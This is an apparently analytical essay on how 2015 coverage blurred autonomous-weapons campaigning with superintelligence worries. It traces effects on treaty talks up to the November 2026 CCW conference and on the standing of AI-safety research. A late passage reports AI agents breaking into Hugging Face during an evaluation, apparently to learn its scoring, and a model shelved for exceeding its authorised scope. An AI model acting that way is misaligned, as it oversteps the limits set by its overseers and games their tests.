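This is the best evidence here against the claim that the public is confused, but it is indirect. Only one of the four statements about AI risk mentions humanity's existence, and fear of unemployment has little to do with superintelligence. That one statement is also ambiguous, because somebody who expects killer robots to wipe us out could agree with it without having thought about superintelligence. Jungherr and colleagues could get a clearer answer from their existing data by comparing that one statement with the three on lethal autonomy.

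The survey also supports Horowitz's view that opinions depend on how a question describes the weapons. Americans agreed very strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.05. But they rated the appropriateness of a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield at 4.31 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many people gave no opinion. In France, 28.5% answered "cannot assess" to all six questions about military uses of AI, compared with 6.6% in China.

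### The question nobody asked

None of these studies asked people what they thought the danger was after reading about it. More broadly, Bode et al. (2024) noted in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that relatively little was known about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would show each participant one of five versions, chosen at random, of AP's report on the July letter, which discusses only weapons. One version would have a plain headline and no famous names. The others would each add one element: "killer robots" in the headline, a *Terminator* still, the names of Musk and Hawking, or Hawking's 2014 warning. Researchers would then ask everyone, "According to this report, what are the signatories mainly worried about?" The possible answers would be people using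 weapons that choose their own targets, machines escaping human control and turning on humanity, both equally, or don't know.

A second question would test whether people understood that the two problems need different remedies: "If every country obeyed a ban on these weapons, would that prevent the danger of an AI far more intelligent than humans?" Participants would say whether they supported a ban only after answering this question. Researchers could then measure confusion separately from its effect on support for a ban. If the Hawking version doubled the number of wrong answers but left support unchanged, for example, the earlier experiments would have missed the confusion.

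If 30% of people misread the plain version, the experiment would need about 1,400 readers per version, or 7,000 in all, to reliably detect a rise to 35%. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed more people than that. The experiment would measure how each technique affects readers now, but readers in 2015 had heard much less about AI and may have been easier to mislead.

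## What the mixing did to the debate on a weapons treaty

More than eleven years after the July letter, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Science fiction probably did not prevent one, because the governments that blocked a treaty had military reasons and showed few signs of misunderstanding the weapons. It did make the campaigners' work harder, and the best evidence of this dates from before the letter.

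### Russell's complaint about the Terminator

In his 2022 essay, Russell blamed Terminator pictures for two misunderstandings. One is that autonomous weapons are science fiction, and the other is that the problem is Skynet becoming conscious, hating humans and trying to kill everyone. Either could weaken support for a treaty, because people who think the weapons are imaginary see nothing to ban, and those who fear Skynet may be very worried but would get no protection from a hostile computer by banning armed quadcopters.

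Russell's best evidence concerns the first misunderstanding. After he addressed the CCW meeting in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Yet earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer with government links had unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone. Russell told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the drone was originally advertised as able to hit human targets autonomously, using face recognition (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

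A diplomat's angry reply, recalled years later by the man who received it, is weak evidence. It shows that the diplomat found the accusation of science fiction useful. It is unclear whether he believed it, and nothing suggests that newspaper pictures had persuaded him.

Russell helped make the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) to show people what the weapons would really be like, and stills from it gradually replaced Terminators in press illustrations. In June 2023 he told the Lords that the media had mostly stopped putting a Terminator on every article and often wrote about an actual weapon instead. He said again that the Terminator pictures had misled people, but mentioned only the first misunderstanding, that the weapons were far off and nobody needed to worry. He was drawing on his experience of giving hundreds of interviews and cited no study of readers. The survey experiments give his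 view little support, since they found that reminders of films barely changed most Americans' opinions.

The decline of the pictures is a rough test of whether they seriously hindered the talks. If they did, the talks should have become easier as the pictures disappeared. Support for a treaty did grow, but the appearance of real weapons in wars could explain that just as well, and the main opponents did not change their position.

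### Film robots before 2015

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had surveyed Americans about the weapons, also interviewed campaigners and watched them at work. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she wrote that journalists were invoking the Terminator and *Battlestar Galactica* in reports on military robots as early as 2007. ICRAC, the robot arms control group that scientists and philosophers had founded, raised its concerns in 2009 and asked experienced disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because the hype made them afraid that people would see the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears.

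The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not start until 2013. Science fiction did its clearest harm to the cause before then, by keeping organisations that knew how to win a weapons ban away from the subject for several years. They may have had other reasons for refusing to take it up, and Carpenter relied on what they told her. But coverage of the July 2015 letter cannot have caused the delay, which had ended two years earlier.

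Campaigners expected mockery and prepared for it. Article 36, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, mentioned in its early statement that people might dismiss military robots as "science fiction". The Campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, its coordinator, said the Campaign had told reporters in its first press release that the subject was not the Terminator. Even the name "killer robots" was partly a defence. Marc Garlasco, a veteran campaigner, compared it to a *Game of Thrones* character's advice to wear an insult as armour, and thought it effective to mention science fiction early and then drop it. Karlin Lillington, however, thought the name invited the mockery.

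Carpenter attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, where 17 experts spoke and 87 countries sent delegates. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*, and Mashable wrote that the "robopocalypse" might be coming. Reporters were therefore already using science fiction to cover autonomous weapons before Musk and Hawking gave their famous warnings.

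Inside the meeting, the people who brought up films were defending the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks autonomous weapons could have humanitarian uses, accused the Campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Center for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and said he would take an "objective" view rather than "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter took this as a jab at the campaigners. According to her, their arguments on the floor were about proportionality, distinction and meaningful human control, and none of them had mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator.

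Carpenter therefore attributes the film references first to the press and then to supporters of the weapons. She had said much the same a year earlier in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), where she attributed most of the science fiction to the media and independent bloggers. But that article was about a counterexample, a Terminator video that Tom Malinowski, who had been Human Rights Watch's Washington director, made to argue for caution about the weapons. Carpenter stressed that he made it as an independent commentator, a distinction that many viewers would have missed.

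Some official publications were exceptions too. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter's later article based on her interviews, lists a piece titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", which Wareham published on Human Rights Watch's website on 7 May 2014, six days before the Journal's headline. Campaigners seem to have been better at keeping films out of their diplomatic arguments than out of their publicity.

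The 2014 meeting also shows how the press could hurt campaigners by mixing their cause with warnings about superintelligence, even when the campaigners had not done so themselves. Arkin and Melzer could treat the Campaign's case as an exaggeration because everyone in the room had seen the headlines. But the Campaign was making a legal argument, and calling it hype did not address that argument.

### Thirty years or eighteen months

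The Russian ambassador could have concluded that the weapons were decades away without being influenced by science fiction. Human Rights Watch gave almost the same estimate, 20 to 30 years, and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners repeated it. Russell, whose colleagues in robotics expected the weapons to take 18 months at most, could not understand that estimate. Even Britain's Ministry of Defence thought that some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios.

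The two groups may have been estimating different things, a difference that a diplomat who heard only the numbers would not have noticed. Russell started from parts that already existed in 2015: quadcopters that could fly through narrow windows in formation, and self-driving car software that could track people on video. He argued that building a weapon from them was easier than building a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes. Human Rights Watch was more concerned with machines that would replace soldiers and have to apply the laws of war, and those are much harder to make.

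Campaigners used their estimate to argue for acting early, but a government that preferred to wait could cite the same number to argue that there was no hurry. The July letter helped the case for a treaty here because its forecast of "years, not decades" was shorter than the campaigners' own.

Later events have given the roboticists more support, although the record is disputed. A 2021 UN report said that Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and Russell counts this as an autonomous attack. In May 2023, however, the Turkish ambassador told the CCW that the Kargu had never been autonomous and that calling it so was slander. Russell also told the Lords that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly armies had introduced such weapons, partly, he said, because officials feared breaking the laws of war. The roboticists were probably right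 about what engineers could build in 18 months, but they were not forecasting how soon armies would use it widely.

### The British definition

Britain also placed autonomous weapons in the distant future, but did so through its definition of them. It described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. Russell told the Lords that a weapon that followed identifiable rules counted only as "automated". His quadcopter, which does not understand what its commander wants to achieve, would almost certainly have counted as automated too.

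Christian Enemark, a professor who submitted evidence to the same committee, wrote in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the government's definition seemed to apply only to weapons controlled by "some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future". Article 36's *Lords AI committee* placed it "in the realm of science fiction", and Russell said that the government had defined "the empty set". Article 36 and Russell both wanted a treaty, so they had a reason to be harsh. But the wording supports them, because no weapon in service in 2015 understood intent.

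The definition made it easy to renounce autonomous weapons while opposing a ban on them. In 2013 Lord Astor said that the Ministry of Defence did not intend to develop systems that operated without human intervention. Three years later, AI researchers wrote to the government asking it to consider a ban. Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, replied that fully autonomous systems did not exist and perhaps never would. He said it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

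Russell pointed out that if Britain meant the same thing by autonomous weapons as other countries did, it would be giving up a possibly decisive weapon while insisting that its enemies remain free to use it, a policy he called "military suicide". If Britain meant only machines that might never exist, its promise did not require it to give anything up. He nonetheless told the committee that he had always found the British a good-faith participant in the talks.

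Parliament complained about the government's definition twice. In 2018 the Lords committee on AI called it "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and asked the government to change it within eight months. Army Technology reported the committee's warning that without an agreed definition, Britain could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". Lord Holmes, who had worked on the 2018 report, recalled six years later in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that the one line the press wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee". If he remembered correctly, the press reported a request for a clearer definition of real weapons as a prediction of doom.

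By the time the second Lords committee reported in December 2023, the problem had changed. The committee found that Britain had no operational definition at all, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* called surprising. The government has also withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, the doctrine that set out British terminology for such systems. In an April 2024 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2024), a peer quoted the Ministry of Defence's reasons for not adopting a new definition. The ministry said that a narrow definition could soon become outdated and might hinder international talks, and that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation".

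That remark is the closest to an official statement that popular ideas about killer robots had interfered with policy. But the ministry could equally have meant the legal and diplomatic meanings that the terms had picked up during years of negotiation. There is also no sign that films or news reports produced the original definition. The withdrawn doctrine updated a 2011 UK government note, so the British approach may well predate both the July letter and the Campaign.

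Russell told the Lords that the US definition was similar to the UN's, yet the United States opposed a binding treaty. Similarly, a clearer British definition might not have changed Britain's vote, though it would have made the discussions easier to follow and removed an excuse.

### What the campaign gained

The publicity helped the campaigners. The July letter made news around the world, and the Financial Times supported a ban, calling autonomous weapons "a nightmare the world has no cause to invent". This pleased Russell, who remarked that the paper was not known for pacifism.

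Part of the publicity probably came from the mixing. Musk and Hawking were in most of the first day's headlines, and their signatures were newsworthy partly because both men had already warned that AI could threaten humanity. Without those warnings, Hawking's signature would have shown only that a famous physicist had an opinion about weapons. It is harder to argue that the film pictures helped. The Financial Times could support a ban because the letter gave it an argument, and that argument would have been the same without pictures from the Terminator films.

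Even so, the Congressional Research Service's short guide to autonomous weapons, written for members of the US Congress, listed arguments for and against the weapons. Until 2022, it left out the one that AI researchers considered most important, that small, cheap weapons launched in huge numbers would be weapons of mass destruction. Russell did not blame the Terminator for this omission. He also considered the debate over accidental targeting a distraction, although it was a serious debate.

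### Military interest and the talks in 2026

Russell's account of the diplomacy offers a simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty. He suspected that American and British diplomats disliked his 2015 presentation because they wanted to keep their military superiority over any enemy that might develop AI weapons. In Geneva, the diplomats generally argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by identifying targets faster and more accurately, so they evidently didn't consider the weapons imaginary.

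A CCW review conference in December 2021 ended without agreement on binding rules. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* said that Russia and the United States were not interested in binding limits because of their large arms industries. Stern wrote that Russia traditionally refuses to commit itself in advance, and that the Americans openly preferred a non-binding text. Another difficulty, according to Stern, was that nobody had settled how far the restrictions should go when AI has both military and civilian uses. Britain gave a similar reason in 2024, when the government said, according to Computer Weekly, that its priority with military AI was to maximise its capability against adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible".

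People looking for a compromise treated the dispute as one about interests. In late 2019, Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only those below a certain weight and explosive payload. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a ban would prevent massacres by swarms of small weapons but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. That concession would have been unnecessary if opponents of a ban had merely been confused by films, because an explanation would have been enough.

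Science fiction could still have given governments that did not want a treaty an excuse. In 2016 or 2017 they could say that the weapons were imaginary, and mocking headlines made this sound more reasonable. It is impossible to say how much delay this caused. The excuse is much weaker now that armies have used weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but opposition to a treaty has continued without it.

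The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. The disputes were about legal force and procedure, and the reports mention no one who claimed that the weapons were science fiction.

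The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month before. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

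For now the agreement creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) noted, and the existing laws of war still apply. The experts' work is due in 2028. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any of its 128 member states can block the result.

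## What the mixing did to the standing of superintelligence research

By early 2015, journalists and some AI researchers were using "killer robots" as a mocking name for the fear of superintelligence. The name made it easy to dismiss the fear without discussing the argument behind it, and one such dismissal was later used to answer people worried about weapons. Coverage of the July letter cannot have started the mockery, because the mockery came first. Most researchers who doubted the danger also had a better reason than bad headlines, since they thought superintelligence was a very long way off.

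### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known of these dismissals in response to warnings by Musk and Hawking. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, originally an interview with Fusion, he says that he does not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he does not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but saw no productive way to work on either now. Robohub listed the interview under the same title on 27 February 2015, five months before the July letter.

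Ng was not talking about weapons. The words "killer robots" appear only in the interview's headline, which a reader who knew of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots might have taken for an argument for a ban. In July, Fusion used the phrase for actual weapons in Daniela Hernandez's article on "autonomous killer robots". Members of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were less likely to misunderstand Ng. The post there was called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", an older term for a misaligned superintelligence.

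Ng later used the phrase himself. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes another version of the remark from 2015, in which he says there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future" and, in the same sentence, talks about AI turning evil. By March 2016 he had shortened it. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told a conference in San Francisco, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Without the word "evil", the remark could easily be taken to mean that autonomous weapons were centuries away, although Britain's Ministry of Defence already thought some degree of autonomy achievable.

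At least one group of writers treated Ng's remark about Mars, which concerned superintelligence, as an expert's opinion on weapons. In 2017, 116 technology leaders signed another open letter, which urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In *AI's Promise and Risks*, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) described the letter, remarked that not everyone was as concerned, and quoted Ng as their example. In this case the mixing hurt the weapons campaign, because it made a leading AI researcher seem to disagree with the signatories about a subject he had not been discussing.

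CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet* dismissed the two concerns together. It treated the idea that autonomous systems will overtake and replace humans as a misleading story like *Terminator*, and called the "killer robot" a focal point for such apocalyptic fears. It then turned to whether to send people or robots into combat. That is a reasonable question about weapons, but the answer has no bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

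### Anger at the headlines

In January 2015, a month before Ng's interview, Popular Science protested about the coverage of that month's AI letter. The writer singled out headlines from CNET and BBC News for criticism, and complained that neither story quoted anyone who had helped to produce the letter. Reporters had instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking. Neither man was an AI researcher, but the writer called their "endlessly recycled quotes" a "goldmine" for editors in a hurry. Reporters treated the July letter in much the same way.

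The writer accused journalists of lying, but most of the article's evidence suggests they were rushing. The article also shows that the coverage upset people who wanted superintelligence studied. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had hoped the letter would present AI researchers as responsible people trying to build something beneficial.

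The article was also hard on superintelligence research. The writer described the researchers who were extremely concerned as a tiny minority, and argued that there was nothing to guard against until somebody showed that the catastrophe was possible in principle. The writer added that science should not concern itself with "superstition couched in scientific jargon". A reader who accepted the complaint about journalists would probably have thought less of the research as well. After Musk pledged his $10 million, the writer admitted in an update to having underplayed FLI's interest in the subject. Reporters had exaggerated what the January letter said, but some of the people behind it were worried about superintelligence.

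Bart Selman, who had signed the letter, gave Popular Science a technical reason for doubt. He said people with 20 or 30 years in the field knew that giving a system more resources does not necessarily produce an explosive increase in what it can do. A program may be able to solve a problem in principle but fail in practice because the number of variables grows too quickly. This objection did not depend on whether the headlines about the letter were accurate.

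### Geist's reply to Bostrom and Musk

Edward Moore Geist of Stanford wrote that summer's most detailed criticism. His reply to Bostrom's book, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015), appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 30 July, two days after the July letter's launch. He called the book a solution that would not work "to a problem that probably does not exist".

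Bostrom thought that a machine of roughly human intelligence might improve itself so quickly that it became vastly more intelligent within minutes, hours or days. Geist replied that AI researchers had already tried something similar. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its current position with its goal and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. It could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry, and they even tried to get it to improve itself. But it was bad at practical problems, whose rules and conditions are rarely all spelled out. By the 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford had concluded that a program's power came from its knowledge, and that almost any method of inference would do. If he was right, a machine could not become superintelligent just by refining its own reasoning.

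Geist's argument is mainly against a sudden leap. He accepted that human-level AI was possible, and a system that acquired its knowledge slowly could still have the wrong objective. He was too pessimistic about how machines would acquire knowledge, since later systems have learned a great deal from text. One of the scenarios he criticised began with an AI solving protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins very accurately. But it had learned from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, which fits Geist's view that knowledge matters more than clever inference.

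Geist kept the two concerns separate. He agreed with Bostrom that it hardly matters whether a dangerous machine is conscious. He also took military AI seriously, warning that submarine-hunting drones could soon overturn old strategic assumptions and make the threat from nuclear weapons more pressing. TRANSCEND Media Service (2015) mixed the two concerns when it reprinted his article on 17 August with a *Terminator* picture, which it had apparently added itself, and a caption about the July letter.

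Readers of the technology site Slashdot discussed the article on 1 August, in a thread titled *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The first commenter said that autonomous killing machines were already feasible and that talk of superintelligence was deflecting attention from the laws and ethics they needed. Another found it interesting that the people raising the biggest alarm were not AI researchers, and someone replied that Stuart Russell was one. A few commenters cannot represent the public, but the first knew that weapons and superintelligence were different subjects, and objected to talk of superintelligence because it drew attention away from weapons.

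### Two nominees for the Luddite Award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for obstructing innovation. ITIF (2015) listed the two concerns separately. The first nominee was "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, who predicted an AI apocalypse. The second was people seeking a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and Noam Chomsky. In January, ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the public vote.

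Some news reports combined the nominees. In *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Bolton (2016) wrote in The Independent that the winners had received the award for their warnings about AI and killer robots. He also wrote that the July letter had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators and perhaps ending humanity, but the letter contains no such warning. According to the headline of Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015), Musk's offence was "comparing artificial intelligence to killer robots", though ITIF had nominated nobody for making that comparison.

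ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, linked the two causes in the report that accompanied the nominations. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the campaign against autonomous weapons, "much like the fight over artificial intelligence", worked against innovations that would improve people's lives. He objected to both on the same grounds, but that doesn't mean he confused them. His understanding of superintelligence was weaker. He thought it premature to worry about Skynet "becoming self-aware", because he believed full autonomy was closer to a century away than a decade. However, the argument about misalignment does not depend on self-awareness.

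Atkinson mainly complained that frightening people would reduce funding for AI. Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They grouped both open letters under one "beneficial-AI agenda" but defended them with different arguments. On weapons, they pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished after the bans on biological and chemical weapons. On superintelligence, they argued that answers to the hardest safety questions might take decades to find, so it was sensible to start before anyone needed them. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* likewise defended worries about losing control of AI and worries about robotic warriors separately.

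The funding figures contradicted Atkinson. Russell and Tegmark said that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified. For research on keeping AI beneficial, they counted $10 million from Musk, a later $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation, and the billion dollars promised to OpenAI, the research company Musk had just co-founded, though that money was for building AI as well as making it safe. These sums are also evidence that ridicule did not keep superintelligence research from being funded. It might have attracted more money without the killer-robot jokes, but the publicity that produced the jokes probably attracted some of the donors too.

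### Competence and the wrong objective

People who worried about superintelligence answered that their critics had the wrong danger in mind. Russell had argued in his November 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* that the main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". As with the robot vacuum cleaner, the trouble starts when a system's objective leaves out something people care about, and a more competent system does more damage.

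FLI put the same case to a general audience in an undated web page. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* takes a typical headline, in which Hawking warns that the rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind, and finds up to three misconceptions behind it:

- **Consciousness.** If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference whether the car has feelings. What matters is what a machine does.
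- **Evil.** People who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants whose hill they flood. The ants lose because the builders are more capable and have other goals.
- **Robots.** A misaligned superintelligence would not need a body. With an internet connection, it could make money on financial markets and pay or manipulate people to act for it.

Another complaint on the page is that journalists illustrating such stories use pictures of menacing, armed metal robots with red eyes, much like those Russell disliked in reports about weapons.

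FLI sometimes used weapons in its own explanations. The page uses a heat-seeking missile to show that a machine can have a goal without being conscious. The example works, but it is an odd choice for an organisation tired of seeing superintelligence presented as an armed machine. The page also recommends an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario that it calls more plausible than the film's.

In June 2016, ITIF published its own list of myths and warned that they could inspire fears that would slow the technology's progress (ITIF 2016). FLI's list did not end the disagreement with other sceptics either. A later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was still explaining that a superintelligence would not need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous, in answer to the science writer Michael Shermer, who seemed to think it would.

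### Were AI researchers confused?

FLI says that many AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines about Hawking and robots, but a researcher can be annoyed by a headline and still understand what Bostrom or Russell argued. One sign of real misunderstanding is an objection that fails against an accurate statement of the danger. Selman's point about resources and Geist's about knowledge both still work against such a statement. The doubts about sentience and evil in Ng's remark miss the argument, but his view that superintelligence was too distant to work on does not depend on them. FLI thought that the quotation misrepresented him. It said that he cared about AI safety and gave priority to short-term problems because he expected progress to take longer.

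Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quoted him and reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from near-term benefits and moral problems. One reason was that AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Researchers could judge the state of the technology from their own work, without relying on the press.

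A 2016 survey comes closest to testing the researchers' understanding. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some read Russell's argument in his own words, including the sentence about consciousness. Of these, 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said the problem was not real. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other AI problems. Most therefore accepted the argument but doubted its urgency, much as FLI described Ng's position.

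Respondents had just read a clear statement of the argument, so their answers do not show what they believed before. Some may have thought until then that Bostrom feared evil robots. Researchers interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. Still, if bad press had turned the profession against the whole subject, far more than 11% should have rejected the problem.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers about both weapons and safety. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics. About two-thirds wanted AI safety to receive more priority, but the survey defined safety broadly enough to include making present-day systems reliable, so this result does not establish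 support for superintelligence research. The survey does show that researchers objected to weapons specifically, not to anything that sounded dangerous.

Newcomers may have been easier to influence. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) wrote that he had become interested in AI two years earlier, full of excitement, but gradually absorbed the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media. They left him with an "ill-defined feeling of hesitation" about where the field was heading. He is only one student, but his experience suggests that vague coverage could also make people uneasy about AI without giving them a specific concern, an effect neither survey would have picked up.

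### The dismissals after eleven years

Ng spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and Atkinson of about a century. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI described the attack in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported separately that month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

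These agents acted outside the limits people had set, which is a small version of the problem Russell described in 2014, though they were not superintelligent and need not have been conscious or evil. Ng's claim that nobody could work productively on such a problem for a very long time therefore now looks mistaken. Geist's claim is more defensible, because he was mainly disputing a leap to superintelligence within days, and a break-in by less capable systems is not evidence of that.

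The complaint that only outsiders were worried is also no longer convincing. In 2015, Popular Science could point out that the most quoted alarmists, Musk and Hawking, were not AI researchers. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the AI industry signed "Pacing the Frontier". Not all of them are researchers, and their signatures do not prove that superintelligence is close, but they know the technology from their work.

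## Whether the two concerns belong together

Journalists who joined the two concerns in July 2015 rarely gave a reason. FLI, which hosted the July letter, has given one, arguing that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for controlling much more capable AI. Some people who worry about superintelligence disagree, and two of the best-known campaigners against the weapons think the fear of superintelligence is misplaced.

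### A rehearsal for governing AGI

In November 2020, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, made a detailed case for the link in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He addressed it to effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because he had the impression that some of them did not take autonomous weapons seriously as a cause. He called governing the weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and many researchers see it as a step towards superintelligence.

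Aguirre's main argument is that both concerns involve races. A government or company that fears coming second to AGI will be tempted to neglect safety, and with weapons the arms race is literal. He thought such races were easy to lose and very hard to win, because a country loses if it fails to compete or if the competition leaves everyone in more danger. If rival powers managed to stop one race, they would gain experience and institutions that they could apply to the next.

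Aguirre chose to start with autonomous weapons because he thought they were the easiest military case. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and few manufacturers were yet making money from the kinds a treaty might ban. Other bodies working on AI rules, such as the OECD, leave out military matters so that their members can agree. In his view, they therefore avoid the questions of national power that would matter most in a race for AGI.

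Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on autonomous weapons, put more weight on the risk of handing decisions to machines. Introducing the institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), she said that the world had to agree that AI should not kill people on the basis of sensor data. Without such an agreement, she said, "we are completely toast with regards to our pursuit of a positive future". She argued that biologists can now celebrate vaccines partly because governments banned biological weapons early, while nuclear weapons held back the peaceful use of nuclear power for decades.

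Russell made a more hopeful version of the argument about races in the same podcast. He expected human-level AI to produce almost unlimited wealth, and thought a country would gain no more from keeping it to itself than from hoarding every copy of a digital newspaper. Governments are used to assuming that whatever one country has, another must go without. He thought agreeing not to race for physical weapons would help them break that habit.

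Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms and unconventional weapons, answered the same question without mentioning AGI. He said that countries build weapons to make themselves safer, but that they had found some, such as chemical and biological weapons, created more danger than they removed. He hoped they would reach the same conclusion about the riskiest autonomous weapons. He could therefore support a new norm without seeing it as preparation for AGI.

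### Wars that nobody ordered

The argument from precedent would work even if the two technologies had nothing in common. But Aguirre and Russell also believe that people could lose control of autonomous weapons, which complicates the contrast between intended harm from weapons and unintended harm from misaligned systems.

The trouble begins when autonomous weapons fight each other. A commander wants to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it can defeat it. Russell compared this to rock, paper, scissors, in which a player who always plays rock soon meets an opponent who always plays paper. Each side therefore has a reason to build weapons that adapt and to let them react faster than any human can follow. During the Cold War, people in the chain of command stopped false alarms from leading to nuclear launches, but a system that reacts this fast would respond to a false alarm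 as quickly as to a real attack.

Two opposing autonomous weapons systems could together start a war that no one wanted, even if neither was superintelligent or had a faulty goal. Each might be doing exactly what its designers had asked.

Aguirre used this danger to answer the claim that robots would save soldiers' lives. If replacing soldiers with machines saves *S* lives but raises the probability of a nuclear war from *p* to *q*, and such a war would kill *N* people, expected deaths fall only if *S* is greater than (*q* − *p*) × *N*. Aguirre put *N* at between one and seven billion in the first year. If the machines saved 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war killed one billion people, raising the probability of war by one in 20,000 would cancel the benefit.

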